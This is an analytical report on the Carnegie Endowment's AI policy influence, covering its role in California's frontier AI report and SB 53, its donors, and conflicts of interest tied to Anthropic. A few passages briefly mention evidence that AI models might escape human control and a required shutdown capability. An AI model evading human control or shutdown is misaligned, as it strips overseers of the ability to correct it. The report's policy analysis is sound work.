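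The skeptics have better evidence about what Chinese regulators make companies do. A draft standard from October 2023, for example, would have limited objectionable content to less than 4 percent of each training data set and required acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts on subjects such as ideology and politics. But Sheehan and Singer have better evidence about how the discussion is changing. In *About Matt*, Sheehan says the second version of China's AI safety framework shows growing concern about open-source models, jobs and loss of control over advanced AI. A rule requiring Chinese developers to test for loss of control before releasing a model would be much stronger evidence than another framework.

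Sincerity matters more for some agreements between the two countries than for others. Sheehan's exchanges would be worthwhile even if Chinese officials cared mainly about their own security, because an accident with a Chinese model could harm China first. A mutual slowdown would be riskier without the verification tools Singer wants, since each country would give up progress in return for the other's promise.

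## How does Carnegie use its access to governments?

Carnegie's scholars reach governments by moving in and out of office, joining official expert groups, running task forces, briefing officials and hosting meetings. Their best-documented success on AI is in California, where Carnegie's president and three colleagues helped write a 2025 report that shaped SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. There is little public evidence of similar access to the Trump administration.

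### Into office and back

Carnegie's last three permanent presidents had all held senior government posts. William Burns, a career diplomat and former deputy secretary of state, ran Carnegie from 2015 to 2021, when Joe Biden chose him to direct the CIA. His successor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had worked for three presidential administrations before joining California's Supreme Court, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Cuéllar left Carnegie in July 2026 to run two programs at Stanford University.

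Avril Haines took over on September 28. A lawyer who also studied physics, she had been deputy director of the CIA and Barack Obama's principal deputy national security adviser. As director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025, she led the US intelligence agencies, including the CIA, then run by Burns. When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced her appointment, Haines said that the ideas that spur governments to act often come from outside them.

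Other moves have followed changes of party in the White House. In March 2017, two months after Obama left office, Carnegie hired Denis McDonough, his former chief of staff, for the new technology program. It also announced three senior fellows for a new program on economics and strategy, including Jake Sullivan, all of whom had worked in Obama's administration.

Several people left Carnegie for government when Biden became president in 2021. Sullivan became national security adviser. McDonough became secretary of veterans affairs, according to Wikipedia's *Denis McDonough*. Tim Maurer, who directed Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative, went to advise Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, according to CyberScoop's *Tim Maurer takes front office DHS cybersecurity job advising Mayorkas*. Maurer later worked on technology and democracy at the White House, then returned to Carnegie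 as a senior fellow, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Tim Maurer* page.

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 led people to move from government to Carnegie. Corey Hinderstein and Alasdair Phillips-Robins joined from Biden's administration that year. Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's secretary of homeland security, is now a visiting scholar, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Alejandro N. Mayorkas* page lists AI among the subjects he handled as secretary. His department formed an AI Safety and Security Board of business and civil society leaders in April 2024. According to FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency's AI board*, he hoped the next administration would keep it.

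A scholar's later appointment to government is poor evidence of Carnegie's influence. Burns had a long diplomatic career before Biden chose him, and McDonough's department had little to do with technology policy. His tie to Carnegie may also have been loose, since the Carnegie Endowment's *Denis McDonough* page describes him as a former nonresident scholar. Maurer's move is more relevant because he worked on cybersecurity both at Carnegie and in government.

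### The task force on nuclear proliferation

A think tank can set up a task force to gather influential people without waiting for a government to ask. In October 2024 Carnegie, Harvard's Belfer Center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) convened one on nuclear proliferation. Cuéllar chaired it with Meghan O'Sullivan, the Belfer Center's director, and Ernest Moniz, NTI's chief executive and a former US energy secretary. According to NTI, the members included more than a dozen former senior officials and other experts from both parties.

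The group set out to judge how much weight US strategy should give to stopping proliferation and to compare ways of doing it. The Carnegie Endowment said at the launch that the group planned to finish by mid-2025, and the group published its report that September. Its main recommendations were new agreements with allies, diplomacy with rival powers and a revival of American nuclear exports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Urgent need for revitalized strategy to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2025).

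Carnegie calls the task force the first high-level effort of its kind since 1964. President Lyndon Johnson appointed the 1964 committee, so its members knew he wanted their advice. Three private institutions set up the new task force, however, and the government had no duty to respond to it.

Having members from both parties was useful because the group began its work under Biden and reported under Trump. The new administration could more easily have ignored a report written only by Biden's former officials. The mixed membership may have helped get the report considered, but it isn't evidence that anyone in the administration took the advice.

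### Testimony and briefings

Testimony to a legislature is the easiest kind of advice to check, because committees usually publish it. Anyone can compare a witness's recommendations with what the legislators did. The party that controls a committee usually chooses most of the witnesses, so a scholar's chance of testifying depends partly on elections.

Testimony can also affect the text of a law. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators cited the report that Cuéllar helped lead and evidence from their own hearings as reasons to act on AI's catastrophic risks.

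Briefings are private and leave much less evidence. Carnegie's count of the diplomats its Middle East specialists briefed in 2024 shows that officials were willing to listen, but not what they did afterward. An official may attend a briefing to learn something, to keep up a contact or to hear support for a decision already made. The effects of Carnegie's private dialogues with Chinese experts are hard to judge for the same reason.

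### Carnegie India and the AI summit

Carnegie India hosted several events before India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology hosted the summit itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *Carnegie India to host Global Tech Summit ahead of AI Impact Summit*.

The main event was Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025*, held in New Delhi on December 11, 2025. Carnegie India invited policymakers, companies and researchers to discuss how AI could measurably affect people's lives in fields such as health, farming and education. The dialogue was part of a series of technology conferences that Carnegie India has long run with India's foreign ministry, which gives it regular access to Indian officials.

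Five days later, an event on building a bridge between richer and poorer countries took place in Menlo Park, California. ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* names Carnegie India beside this event in a list of pre-summit meetings. According to The Statesman's *Ex UK PM Sunak to address curtain raiser*, Carnegie India also announced that Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first AI summit in 2023 as British prime minister, would speak at a "curtain raiser" on global cooperation.

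These events gave Carnegie India a chance to influence the discussion before the summit. There is no public evidence that it helped write the summit's agenda or declaration. Carnegie India and the government both emphasized practical benefits, but that doesn't show which influenced the other.

### Why California asked for a report

California offers a much better test, because both the advice and the law are public. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required the developers of large AI models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophe, and it would have created a state board to oversee the models.

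Critics particularly objected to the bill's new legal liability for harm caused by AI and its requirements that developers build in a way to shut their models down and that cloud companies check their customers' identities, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted any new rules to be based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

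The same day, having already rejected the stricter approach, Newsom asked three people to help the state find an alternative: Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li was not neutral, since she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and her AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, as Fortune reported.

### Whose report was it?

The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), has 23 authors. Fourteen were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie:

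- Cuéllar led the project with Li and Chayes.
- Scott Singer was one of two lead writers, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford.
- Jonathan Zittrain was a senior adviser, and is listed under both Carnegie and Harvard.
- Ian Klaus of Carnegie California belonged to the writing and editing group.

According to a notice in the report, its authors acted independently and it does not represent the positions of their institutions. It is therefore not a Carnegie report, but it was more than a personal project of Carnegie's president, Cuéllar, who co-led it. The state requested it, and a member of Carnegie's technology program wrote much of it.

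The invitation probably owed more to Cuéllar's career than to Carnegie. The governor's office introduced him as a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing when it announced the project in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), and gave his Carnegie title only beneath a quotation. A year later, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), it called him a former justice of the state's Supreme Court and left Carnegie out. Cuéllar has since moved to Stanford, so Carnegie may find it harder to get a similar invitation from the state government.

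### What the authors recommended

The group published a draft on March 18, 2025, and received more than 60 responses. Universities, industry and nonprofits each supplied at least a quarter of them. The outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage. The group published the final version on June 17.

Bommasani and colleagues started from a problem described in Bengio's international safety report, which is that governments may make useless rules if they act on weak evidence, but may be too late if they wait for strong evidence. They answered that governments can pass laws that produce evidence, by making companies disclose more and letting outsiders check the information. They also thought evidence should include forecasts as well as past harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

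As historical examples, they cited tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research on smoking, and oil companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, and noted that many had published safety plans. But they concluded that the state should check the companies' claims as well as use their expertise, an approach they called "trust but verify".

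AI companies disclosed too little for anyone to do this well. The paper used an index that scored 14 developers on openness in 2024. They averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15 percent for disclosing what happened after a model's release.

The paper described outside evaluation as essential because a company can't find every danger in its own products. Thousands of independent researchers could search for flaws that a small internal team might miss, and would have no commercial reason to play them down. But many companies' terms of service forbade such research, so researchers who found a flaw risked losing their accounts or being sued. The paper suggested a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

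The final version expressed more concern about catastrophe than the draft. It cited growing evidence that AI models could help novices make biological and other weapons, and that models might escape human control. It also added arguments for protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and strengthened the draft's criticism of rules that depend only on computing power.

### How SB 53 compares with the report

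Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) follows some parts of the group's advice more closely than others.

| Subject | What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires |
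|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosure of data sources, safety and security practices, testing, and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize risk assessments for new models |
| Outside evaluation | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | Large developers describe their use of outside evaluators; no required audits and no protection for researchers |
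| Whistleblowers | Considering protection for contractors, and for reports of dangers that break no law | Protection for reports of catastrophic dangers, but only by employees who work on safety risks |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | The same mix; developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Thresholds | No reliance on computing power alone or on ordinary measures of company size | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

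Incident reporting is the closest match, but the legislators defined an incident very narrowly. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury, or a catastrophe as the law defines it. By then the state may have lost its chance to prevent the harm. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that the high bar would give governments less information for dealing with future dangers.

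The transparency rules also cover less than the authors wanted. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose where they got their data, though an earlier California law requires some information about it. It also doesn't require them to disclose how people use a model after its release, the subject on which companies had scored worst.

The largest gap is in outside evaluation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits of some AI systems, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The group had written that whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information were all key ways to increase transparency. Legislators copied this sentence almost word for word into the law's findings but left out "third-party evaluations". A company must now publish its safety plan and follow it, but it still does most of the checking itself.

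The legislators set the law's thresholds by combining the two measures the report had criticized. The report had said computing power could serve as an easy first filter, so the law doesn't contradict it completely. But the report had also cited DeepSeek as evidence that a small developer can build an influential and risky model. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's threshold, although US government tests had found them much easier to misuse than similar American ones.

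Newsom had made the same complaint about SB 1047, yet he later signed another law that focuses on the largest models. The new law differed mainly in placing a lighter burden on companies. It requires them to publish their plans and report serious incidents, but it creates no new liability for harm and doesn't require them to build in a way to shut models down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large developer.

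### How much credit does the report deserve?

The people who passed SB 53 gave the report much of the credit. The governor's office said the law built on the report's recommendations. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office traced the rules on transparency, incidents and whistleblowers to the report. Politicians have reasons to praise expert advice that supports their plans, so the text of the law is better evidence of the report's influence.

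The strongest evidence is in a section on updating the thresholds. Each year the state's technology department must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how easy this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed the same three tests in the same order. The legislators are unlikely to have arrived at this list independently, even though many people support transparency in general.

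But SB 53 did not begin with the report. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2025, before the draft came out, and said he was watching the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's source. One of them, Economic Security California Action, described the law in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) as the result of a campaign it had led for several years with Wiener and the other two groups. The law also lays the groundwork for a public computing cluster, which the report had not recommended.

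The report most likely changed the form of the law and made it easier for Newsom to sign. He could not easily approve a weaker version of a bill he had vetoed without explaining what was different, and the experts he had chosen gave him an explanation. Wiener could present the new bill as following the advice of the governor's own experts. Without the report, the advocates would probably still have brought back some kind of bill, but Newsom might have vetoed that one too.

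The effect of the law itself is less clear. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, expected it to change little because many of the largest developers already published the required information. She thought the requirement was better than nothing but that the bar was "still quite low", according to Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025). Tech Brew also reported that OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta had lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic had supported it. By the time Newsom signed it, Meta was calling it a step in the right direction, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

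The law at least makes a voluntary practice mandatory. A company that changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own rules. These provisions matter more now that Anthropic has shown how quickly a developer can weaken a promise. But the company still writes the rules, so it can loosen them as long as it explains why.

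### Access under Trump

Carnegie's contacts are strongest among people who served Democratic presidents. Burns, McDonough, Sullivan, Maurer, Mayorkas and Haines all worked in Biden's administration, and none of them went from Carnegie into Trump's. Mayorkas may be an especially poor messenger to Trump's officials because House Republicans impeached him in 2024 over his handling of the border. The Senate dismissed the charges.

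The work in California also put some of Carnegie's scholars on one side of a political fight. In June 2025 Trump was backing a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Newsom's staff released the final report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), followed by praise for the governor's experts. The authors had not endorsed any bill, but they could not control how a politician used their work. The Senate later removed the provision blocking state laws. There is no evidence that Carnegie lost contacts in Washington because of the episode, though it can't have made the report more attractive to Trump's officials.

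Carnegie's scholars have continued to offer the Trump administration advice. Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy published suggestions for replacing Biden's rule on chip exports, and the proliferation task force made recommendations that Trump's officials could use. Publishing advice doesn't require access, so better evidence would be an official request for a study, an appointment, or a policy that follows an unusual Carnegie proposal. The public record contains nothing as clear as the California request, though private meetings may have taken place.

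State governments are a partial substitute for the federal government. Singer and Phillips-Robins argued that California and the federal government are the two US jurisdictions best placed to bind frontier developers. They also expected other states to copy California's SB 53, and New York has since adopted its own law on frontier AI. Because the federal government was mostly declining to act, access to California's government was worth more than it would usually be to a foreign policy think tank. But a state can't negotiate a treaty with China or decide which chips American companies may export, so Carnegie still needs to reach federal officials with much of its AI work.

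### Does closeness soften criticism?

Advisers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, and the response to SB 53 by Cuéllar, Li and Chayes raises some concern about this. On the day Newsom signed the law, they issued a joint statement that it moved the state toward the "trust but verify" principles in their report. They did not mention that the law lacked audits and protection for outside researchers, which would have been the main means of verification. Cuéllar later took on roles at Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

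Singer's article with Phillips-Robins was more candid. They wrote that legislators had removed the audits and narrowed incident reporting, and they disclosed in a footnote that Singer had been a lead writer of the report. But they did not argue that the audits should have stayed, and they called the law a "blueprint" for other governments. Ji, who had no part in the report, was blunter about the law's limits. Singer and Phillips-Robins were mainly writing a guide to the law, which may explain the difference, so it is weak evidence that access made Singer more lenient.

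Newsom could also have ignored a harsher report. By accepting a role in an official process, the Carnegie authors got specific language into a law that applies to the world's leading AI companies. Their best chance to press for the missing parts comes in 2027. The technology department must recommend by January 1 of that year whether to change the thresholds, and the state will start to produce annual summaries of the incidents developers report. If the summaries list almost no incidents, the Carnegie authors will have to judge whether AI has been safe or the law defines incidents too narrowly, and decide whether to share that judgment with the government that invited them.

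## Who pays for the work, and how independent is it?

On its technology program page, the Carnegie Endowment claims that "more than 100 years of independence insulate us from the industry and government capture" that limits many others. Capture means an outside interest controls people who are supposed to judge it impartially. Carnegie's age alone offers little protection, since the program dates only from 2017. The work's current funders and the other posts Carnegie's leaders hold matter more.

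No AI company is known to pay for a large part of Carnegie's budget. Personal ties are a bigger concern. Carnegie's previous president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, held a post overseeing Anthropic during his last six months in office and became an Anthropic executive within weeks of leaving.

### Grants for Sheehan's research

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded Matt Sheehan's work twice. In March 2022 it recommended a grant of $597,717 over two years for a project he led on international AI governance. In April 2025 it recommended another $443,732 over two years for research that also covered frontier AI companies. Both grants were part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, lists the second grant as resulting from a request for proposals.

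The second grant is worth about $222,000 a year, or 0.4 percent of the $53.7 million that Carnegie spent in 2025. Carnegie could easily continue without it, but Sheehan's project might not. The grant is slightly more than the top salary Carnegie advertised for a senior fellow that year, which doesn't include benefits, travel or research assistance. A donor's small share of Carnegie's budget is therefore poor evidence that a particular researcher could do without that donor's money.

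The Packard Foundation lists five grants to Carnegie since 2023, worth $2,625,000 in all. Only one is specifically for AI, a $200,000 grant in 2025 for a year's research on the technology's benefits and risks for democracy. The largest, $1,125,000 over three years, combined general support for Carnegie with core support for its nuclear, democracy and global order programs. Core support leaves a program free to choose its own projects, so it gives the donor less influence than a grant for a particular study.

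### Technology companies and foundations

The Carnegie Endowment groups its donors by the size of their gifts. In the year to June 2024, its donors included several technology companies and people who had made their money in technology. The table shows some of the donors most relevant to AI.

| Donor | Amount | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $1 million to $2 million | Technology program |
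| Tides Foundation | $1 million to $2 million | Technology program |
| Google | $550,000 to $999,999 | Technology program and Corporate Circle |
| Reid Hoffman | $250,000 to $549,999 | Carnegie California |
| OpenAI | $100,000 to $249,999 | Technology program |
| Nvidia | $25,000 to $99,999 | Corporate Circle |
| Schmidt Futures | $25,000 to $99,999 | Asia Program, for a US-China dialogue on AI |

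Anthropic was not among the donors that year. The Ford, Packard and Hewlett foundations each gave at least $1 million to a group of programs that included the technology program, but Carnegie doesn't say how it divided the money.

Carnegie doesn't publish the technology program's budget either, but the size bands allow a rough estimate. Donors who supported only that program gave it at least $3.1 million. OpenAI's gift was less than 8 percent of this money. Google could have supplied up to a quarter of the program's donations, if its gift was near the top of the band and all of it went to the program. The true share was probably lower, because the estimate leaves out Ford, Packard and Hewlett.

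Some donors' names reveal little about where the money came from. The Tides Foundation, for example, often passes on money from other people. Carnegie says it knows and vets every donor, including those who give anonymously or through such funds, but readers can't check this.

Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program also has its own donor list, which is less useful. It gives 34 names without dates or amounts, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Open Philanthropy, but neither Google nor OpenAI. It still uses the names Facebook and Twitter, so it is probably old. A leading AI developer that has funded the program is missing from the list.

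### Money from governments

The US government paid Carnegie $877,662 in the year to June 2024, less than 2 percent of its operating expenses. The donors included US European Command, which supported work on Russia, and the Energy Department, which supported the nuclear program.

Foreign governments have given Carnegie more, at least $13.8 million since 2019, according to the Think Tank Funding Tracker, a database run by the Quincy Institute. That is roughly 4 or 5 percent of what Carnegie spent over that period, judging by its tax filings on ProPublica. In March 2026, the tracker ranked Carnegie sixth among American foreign policy think tanks for foreign government funding.

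Japan made an especially large gift of $7 million to endow a chair at Carnegie for work toward a world without nuclear weapons. George Perkovich was the first to hold the chair, while he was also the vice president overseeing the technology program. A foreign government therefore helped pay for the post of the person in charge, though there is no sign that this affected the work on AI.

Carnegie's funders are more closely tied to its work in India. The country's foreign ministry, which runs a series of technology conferences with Carnegie India, gave the center between $25,000 and $99,999. The Indian subsidiaries of Google, Microsoft and Facebook each gave an amount in the same range. Carnegie India's events were meant to bring together the government's and these companies' views on AI, and the center took money from both.

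Carnegie accepts government money only from liberal democracies with "aligned interests", and uses sources such as Freedom House to decide which countries qualify. The technology program's old donor list includes Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, although Freedom House rates Singapore only partly free. That gift may have come before the rule. The rule protects more against influence from hostile governments than from friendly ones, which have their own interests in AI policy.

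Carnegie's endowment is the best support for its claim of independence. Investment returns provided $17.3 million for operations in the year to June 2024, about 35 percent of operating expenses. A donor who dislikes a paper can't take this money away, so Carnegie can pay for some work that no donor wants. But it needs donors for much of its work, and 94 percent of the new contributions that year came with restrictions on how or when Carnegie could use them.

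### Karnofsky's conflict of interest

Holden Karnofsky moved directly from Open Philanthropy to Carnegie in April 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role in it. But he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being", so he was writing for Carnegie while helping to govern one of its funders. There is no public evidence that he had any part in the second grant to Sheehan, a year later.

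Karnofsky also disclosed that he was married to the president of a major AI company. She is Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, who previously worked at OpenAI. He had said elsewhere that he had a financial interest in both companies through her.

A reader replied that this conflict seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy, since he might be among the people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. He did not think a sale would make much difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He added that he would have no control over grants at Carnegie, and that readers would have to decide how much weight to give the conflict.

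Karnofsky also argued that almost everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares, if it affected them at all. This is convincing for a pause, but less so for his Carnegie papers on if-then commitments, because Anthropic already had such a policy. An industry standard based on that policy might cost Anthropic less than it would cost its rivals, and might make stricter laws seem less urgent.

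Karnofsky was unusually frank in disclosing his tie to Anthropic, but readers still have to judge whether it influenced his ideas. An official who heard those ideas secondhand might not know about the tie. Karnofsky later joined the company, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

### From Carnegie's president to Anthropic's policy chief

Anthropic (2026) announced on January 21, 2026, that Cuéllar was joining its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. The Trust is meant to hold the company to that purpose. It selects members of Anthropic's board, and has chosen Reed Hastings and Jay Kreps, among others. It also advises the company on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce the risks.

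The trustees choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic and have no financial stake in the company. Cuéllar therefore did not stand to gain from a rise in its value, unlike Karnofsky, who did through his wife. But Cuéllar's two roles gave him conflicting duties. As a trustee, he was supposed to help Anthropic carry out its mission, while as Carnegie's president he ran an institution whose scholars advised governments on how to regulate Anthropic and its competitors.

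By then he had already announced that he would leave Carnegie in July, so the two roles overlapped for about six months. Stanford Law School's biography from this period, *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar*, also lists him on the boards of the AI company Inflection and of LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit for safer AI. Reid Hoffman, the donor to Carnegie California, co-founded Inflection. Cuéllar also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a regular Carnegie donor.

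Cuéllar had planned to return to Stanford, but on August 4 Reuters reported that Anthropic had made him its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions persist*). He would report to Daniela Amodei and manage the company's relations with the US government and other countries. Anthropic said he had stepped down from the Trust to take the job.

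The move raises a question about the Trust as well as about Carnegie, because someone who was supposed to be an independent overseer of Anthropic joined its management. For Carnegie, the timing of the job talks matters most. If they began before he left in July, he had a personal reason to want Anthropic's good opinion while he was still running Carnegie. There is no public evidence that they did, or that he expected a post at Anthropic when he co-led the 2025 report behind California's AI law, which regulates the company.

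Anthropic also appointed the head of another think tank to the Trust, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security. His appointment shows that such roles are accepted in Washington, but they may still do harm. If the heads of two think tanks have ties to Anthropic, agreement between their institutions is weaker evidence that Anthropic is right.

### Carnegie's rules

According to the funding policy on the Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* page, donors can't approve drafts, choose who takes part in a project or influence its findings. Carnegie refuses money that comes with a demand for something in return, including anything that looks like a fee for a service. Anonymous gifts are rare and need the board's approval.

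The policy does not cover the outside posts of Carnegie's own leaders and scholars. Carnegie doesn't seem to have published any rule on these, or any statement that Cuéllar withdrew from decisions about AI after he became a trustee. Anthropic's announcement didn't mention any withdrawal either. Carnegie may well have an internal policy, since large nonprofits have to state on their tax form whether they have one, and Cuéllar may have followed it, but outsiders can't tell.

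A recusal rule would have been useful because Carnegie's president, who doesn't sign off on scholars' conclusions, can still affect which scholars it hires and which subjects it raises money for. When Carnegie announced Cuéllar's departure, its board chair, Jane Hartley, credited him with starting new work on subjects including AI. Carnegie could have let someone else make the main decisions about that work for his last six months, and told readers so.

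### Can donors influence research without touching it?

Critics on both the left and the right argue that think tanks need closer scrutiny. Capital Research Center's *The Carnegie Endowment Could Use Some Sunlight* (2022) called for more openness after the *Daily Caller*, a conservative news site, reported that Carnegie had employed at least 20 members of the Chinese Communist Party while William Burns led it. Mike Rogers, a senior Republican in Congress, asked the Pentagon to suspend its contracts with Carnegie pending an investigation. Many of these employees worked at Carnegie's center in Beijing, where party membership is common among academics, so the number alone is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

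The Quincy Institute, which favors a less military US foreign policy, suggested in *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* that money from governments and military contractors might explain why so many think tanks supported the 2026 war against Iran. But donors also look for institutions that already agree with them, so the money may not explain the support. The institute's funding tracker also doesn't count money from AI companies or private foundations, so it can't measure their influence, which matters most for Carnegie's AI work.

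A donor can change the debate without seeing a draft, by choosing which existing views to fund. Open Philanthropy worries about catastrophic risks from AI, and it paid for research by Sheehan, who has found growing concern about those risks in China. He may be entirely right, but a donor who thought such fears were exaggerated would probably have funded different research, and officials would have heard more about that instead.

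Sheehan's work is also the best evidence that funding did not determine the findings. He reported that his Chinese contacts ranked catastrophic risk far below job losses as a concern. A researcher trying to please this donor might have played that down.

Carnegie also publishes a list of its donors every year, and its *Annual Reports* page has reports going back to 2015. This is more disclosure than usual. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* gave only nine of the top 50 American think tanks full marks for openness, and its 2026 update found that about 40 percent disclosed no donors. John Judis, a journalist who spent several years at Carnegie, wrote in 2014 that he had not come across anything "untoward" there. Carnegie did not yet have a technology program, so his account is little help in judging its work on AI.

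Cuéllar's views may be another reason to be careful about attributing Carnegie's choice of research topics to Anthropic's influence. In April 2024, almost two years before Cuéllar joined the Trust, Karnofsky described him as an advocate for taking the biggest risks from AI seriously. Anthropic may have chosen him because he already shared many of its concerns.

### Does Carnegie's writing favor Anthropic?

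Some Carnegie publications fit Anthropic's positions well. Karnofsky supported policies like Anthropic's in his 2024 papers, and in September 2026 Anton Leicht and Scott Singer were sympathetic to Dario Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown. Carnegie's former president had started working for Anthropic about a month earlier.

Others at Carnegie disagree with Anthropic. Alasdair Phillips-Robins told readers not to panic about chip sales to China, which Amodei wants to stop, and Sheehan wants to keep chips out of safety talks, whereas Amodei links the two. In November 2026, Sheehan and his co-author argued that much of Beijing's hostility to the slowdown plan came from what Amodei had written about China. They published this argument, which was unwelcome to Anthropic, after Cuéllar had taken charge of the company's relations with governments.

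These articles show that Carnegie's scholars can contradict Anthropic in public, but not that the ties had no effect, since outsiders can't know whether scholars avoided proposing some projects or softened sentences before publication. The sample is also small, and most of the articles mention Anthropic only in passing. An article that agrees with Anthropic isn't necessarily biased, because the company may be right.

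Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would be a poor test of Carnegie's independence, because a Carnegie scholar who took Anthropic's side would only have been agreeing with analysts elsewhere. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the Pentagon's action a power play aimed at destroying the company. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) also criticized the Trump administration's pressure on technology companies. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would be a better test, because the company's commercial interests conflicted with a safety commitment that a Carnegie scholar had helped promote.
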